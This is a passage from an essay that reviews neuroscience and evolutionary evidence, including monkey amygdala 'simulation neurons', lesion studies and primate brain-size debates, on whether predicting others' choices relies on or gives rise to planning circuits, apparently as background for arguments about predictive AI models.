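Other experiments have found a clearer division between self and other. Christian and Nastase (2026), in *Hierarchical systems in the default mode network*, had people reason about their own mental states or another person's. Lower parts of the medial prefrontal cortex showed a distinctive pattern only for reasoning about oneself, while higher parts showed one for both. *Neurocomputational mechanisms of confidence in self and others* (2022) found that judging one's own confidence and judging another person's engaged different brain systems. It argues against the view that people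 judge others by projecting themselves. But judging mental states or confidence is a different task from predicting which payment someone will take, so these results don't rule out shared circuits for predicting choices.

A brain scan, like a probe, can show that a region carries a signal without showing that the brain uses it. Studies of brain damage are closer to ablations. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* suggests that the vmPFC is needed for learning from what happens to others. However, *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (2026) reports that people with damage in the wider medial prefrontal cortex could still reason about an opponent's reasoning. The medial prefrontal cortex may therefore be necessary for only some kinds of social prediction.

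### One region, separate neurons

An fMRI signal averages over many neurons, so two tasks can activate the same region while using different cells. Grabenhorst, Báez-Mendoza and colleagues avoided this problem in *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* (2019) by recording 205 individual neurons in the amygdalae of two monkeys. The amygdala is a group of nuclei deep in the brain that helps process rewards and social signals.

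Each monkey took turns with a partner at a touchscreen. On its turn, a monkey saw two objects, one after the other, and chose one. One object gave a large reward 85% of the time and the other did so 15% of the time, and these chances sometimes reversed. The two monkeys had different pairs of objects until the researchers swapped the pairs partway through. The recorded monkeys needed fewer trials to find the better object in a pair they had watched the partner use.

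The activity of 127 neurons reflected an object's value, and these neurons used much the same code whether the monkey had learned that value from its own rewards or from watching. Largely separate neurons signalled each monkey's choices. Before the partner moved, 31 neurons signalled which object it would choose, while 37 signalled the recorded monkey's own choices on its own turns, and only 9 signalled both.

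The researchers call the neurons that predicted the partner's choices *simulation neurons*, because their activity on the partner's turns resembled a decision in progress. The values of the two objects had opposite effects on the activity, as if they were competing. The choice signal was stronger when one object was clearly better. In 22 neurons, activity first reflected value and then the coming choice. Other neurons showed the same sequence when the recorded monkey made its own choices.

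Grabenhorst and colleagues propose that the same value neurons feed two separate decision circuits, one for the monkey's own choices and one for its partner's, and that neurons signalling whose turn it is switch on one or the other. The partner circuit seems to have no link to action. On the monkey's own turns, 21 neurons went from signalling a choice to signalling the arm movement needed to make it, but none did so on the partner's turns. Cohen and Hutter argued that a predictor could work out someone's plan internally without any means of acting on it, and these monkeys seem to do this for simple choices.

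The evidence for two circuits is only suggestive. The researchers recorded neurons without altering their activity, so they did not test whether the monkeys needed these neurons to predict the partner. They also kept only neurons that seemed to respond to some event in the task, so the proportions don't apply to the whole amygdala. But the two kinds of choice neuron lay close together, and the researchers warn that a brain scan could easily miss the difference. A shared region in Suzuki and colleagues' experiment could also contain separate circuits.

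### Looking for longer plans

For all these decisions, the people and monkeys only had to value two options and compare them, not work out a sequence of actions. Many other recordings from monkeys have the same limit. For example, *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex*, a review, includes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses only whether to cooperate.

*Neuronal mechanisms of dynamic strategic competition* (Jiang, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) used a longer game, in which a kicker steers a ball across a screen and a goalie moves a bar to block it. The study included 151 pairs of people and two pairs of monkeys, and kickers made between two and three movements per trial on average. In the monkeys, neurons in part of the temporal lobe signalled the actions of both players. When the researchers temporarily inactivated this area, kickers became more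 predictable and goalies responded less well to their opponents.

This intervention is stronger evidence that the area matters for the game than a recording alone would be. But it affected the monkeys' own play in both roles, so it does not isolate the area's role in prediction. Making several movements is also not the same as planning several steps ahead. The timing of each player's last movement alone predicted the winner on about 70% of trials, which suggests that success depended heavily on reacting at the right moment.

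A study of rats comes closer to examining longer plans. Mou and Ji (2025), in *Observational activation of anterior cingulate cortical neurons coordinates hippocampal replay*, recorded neurons in the frontal cortex that were active when a rat ran particular routes through a maze. The same neurons became active again when the rat watched another rat run the maze, but less so on trials where the observer made an error. Their activity also predicted which routes the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, would replay before the observer's own run. Watching a whole route and preparing to run one therefore involved some of the same neurons. However, the observer was using what it saw to guide its own run, which it could do without predicting the other rat's choices.

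Some experiments study how many levels deep people reason about each other. In the game used in *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008), two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each has to consider what the other will do, what the other expects him to do, and so on, and the paper's model estimates how many of these levels a player uses. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (2026) identified the number of levels from people's brain activity with an accuracy of 39% while they were choosing and 43% when they saw the result, compared with 33% by chance. But someone can reason through several levels about a single move, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the number of levels doesn't measure how far ahead people plan.

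When a monkey plans its own movements, some of its neurons represent several future steps. In *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2026), monkeys steered a cursor through a maze. Before the monkeys began, some neurons signalled the first movement, others the second and others the third. An obvious next experiment would have a monkey predict where a partner's cursor will be after three moves. If the neurons for the second and third moves became active in the right order before the partner started, the monkey would probably be using its own planning circuits to make the prediction. The partner would need to face new mazes, because the monkey could otherwise remember the partner's usual routes.

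### Which came first?

Even if that experiment succeeded, it would show monkeys predicting others by using a planning ability they already have, which is the reverse of what Hubinger and colleagues conjectured.

Nicolle and colleagues suggest that the circuits for modelling other people's preferences might also help people plan, because deciding what to do now may require modelling the choices they will make later. The idealised agents of Meulemans and colleagues similarly avoid long searches by predicting their own later actions. But Nicolle and colleagues did not test this idea, and their participants could already plan before the experiment began.

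### Did social life make primates intelligent?

Of the biological evidence considered here, only the evolutionary evidence bears on whether predicting others can lead to planning. In 1976, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that the demands of social life drove the growth of primate intelligence. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in 1988 as the "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis. An animal that can anticipate its rivals and allies can win more food, mates and support. If the hypothesis is right, pressure to predict others helped produce abilities that primates also use to plan.

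The main rival explanation is foraging. According to *Primate comparative neuroscience using magnetic resonance imaging* (2014), early primates may have fed on insects, nectar and flowers among small branches, where food was scattered and its supply changed. These conditions could favour animals that plan their routes, even if they never have to predict another planner. The Sokoban networks likewise learned to plan without another agent to predict.

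Biologists usually test the two explanations by comparing brain sizes across species, correcting for shared ancestry. DeCasien and colleagues (2017) found that diet predicted primate brain size better than measures of social life did. *Why big brains?* (2021) revisited the question with an updated evolutionary tree. Diet appeared in all the best models for primates, but two social measures were also linked to whole-brain size. In carnivores, the results favoured ecological explanations.

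Later work, such as *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022), also found a role for both. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) compared 44 published analyses and found that the result depends partly on how researchers measure the brain. Social life and cognitive ability tended to correlate with the absolute size of the brain and of the neocortex, its outer layer, while diet tended to correlate with brain size relative to body size. These two measures can rank species differently. A gorilla, for example, has a larger brain than a capuchin monkey, but a smaller one relative to its body size.

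The evidence therefore doesn't support diet or social life as the only cause. It also gives little indication of whether larger brains or larger groups came first. In Shultz and Dunbar's causal analysis, neocortex size predicted the size of a species' social groups, which would make sense if larger brains allowed primates to live in larger groups. Group size is also a crude measure of social prediction, since an animal in a large herd may have little need to anticipate what individuals will do.

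Brain size is an even cruder measure of planning. A species can evolve a larger brain because it needs better vision, finer control of its hands or more memory. A more informative test would compare how many steps ahead different species can plan in nonsocial tasks. If social prediction promotes planning, species that face more demanding rivals and allies should plan further ahead than close relatives with similar diets.

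Even that result would give only limited support to the argument about predictors, because natural selection favoured prediction and decision-making together in primates. An animal that foresaw a rival's move gained nothing unless it also chose a good response. A network trained only to forecast, by contrast, is rewarded for accurate predictions regardless of how they are used.
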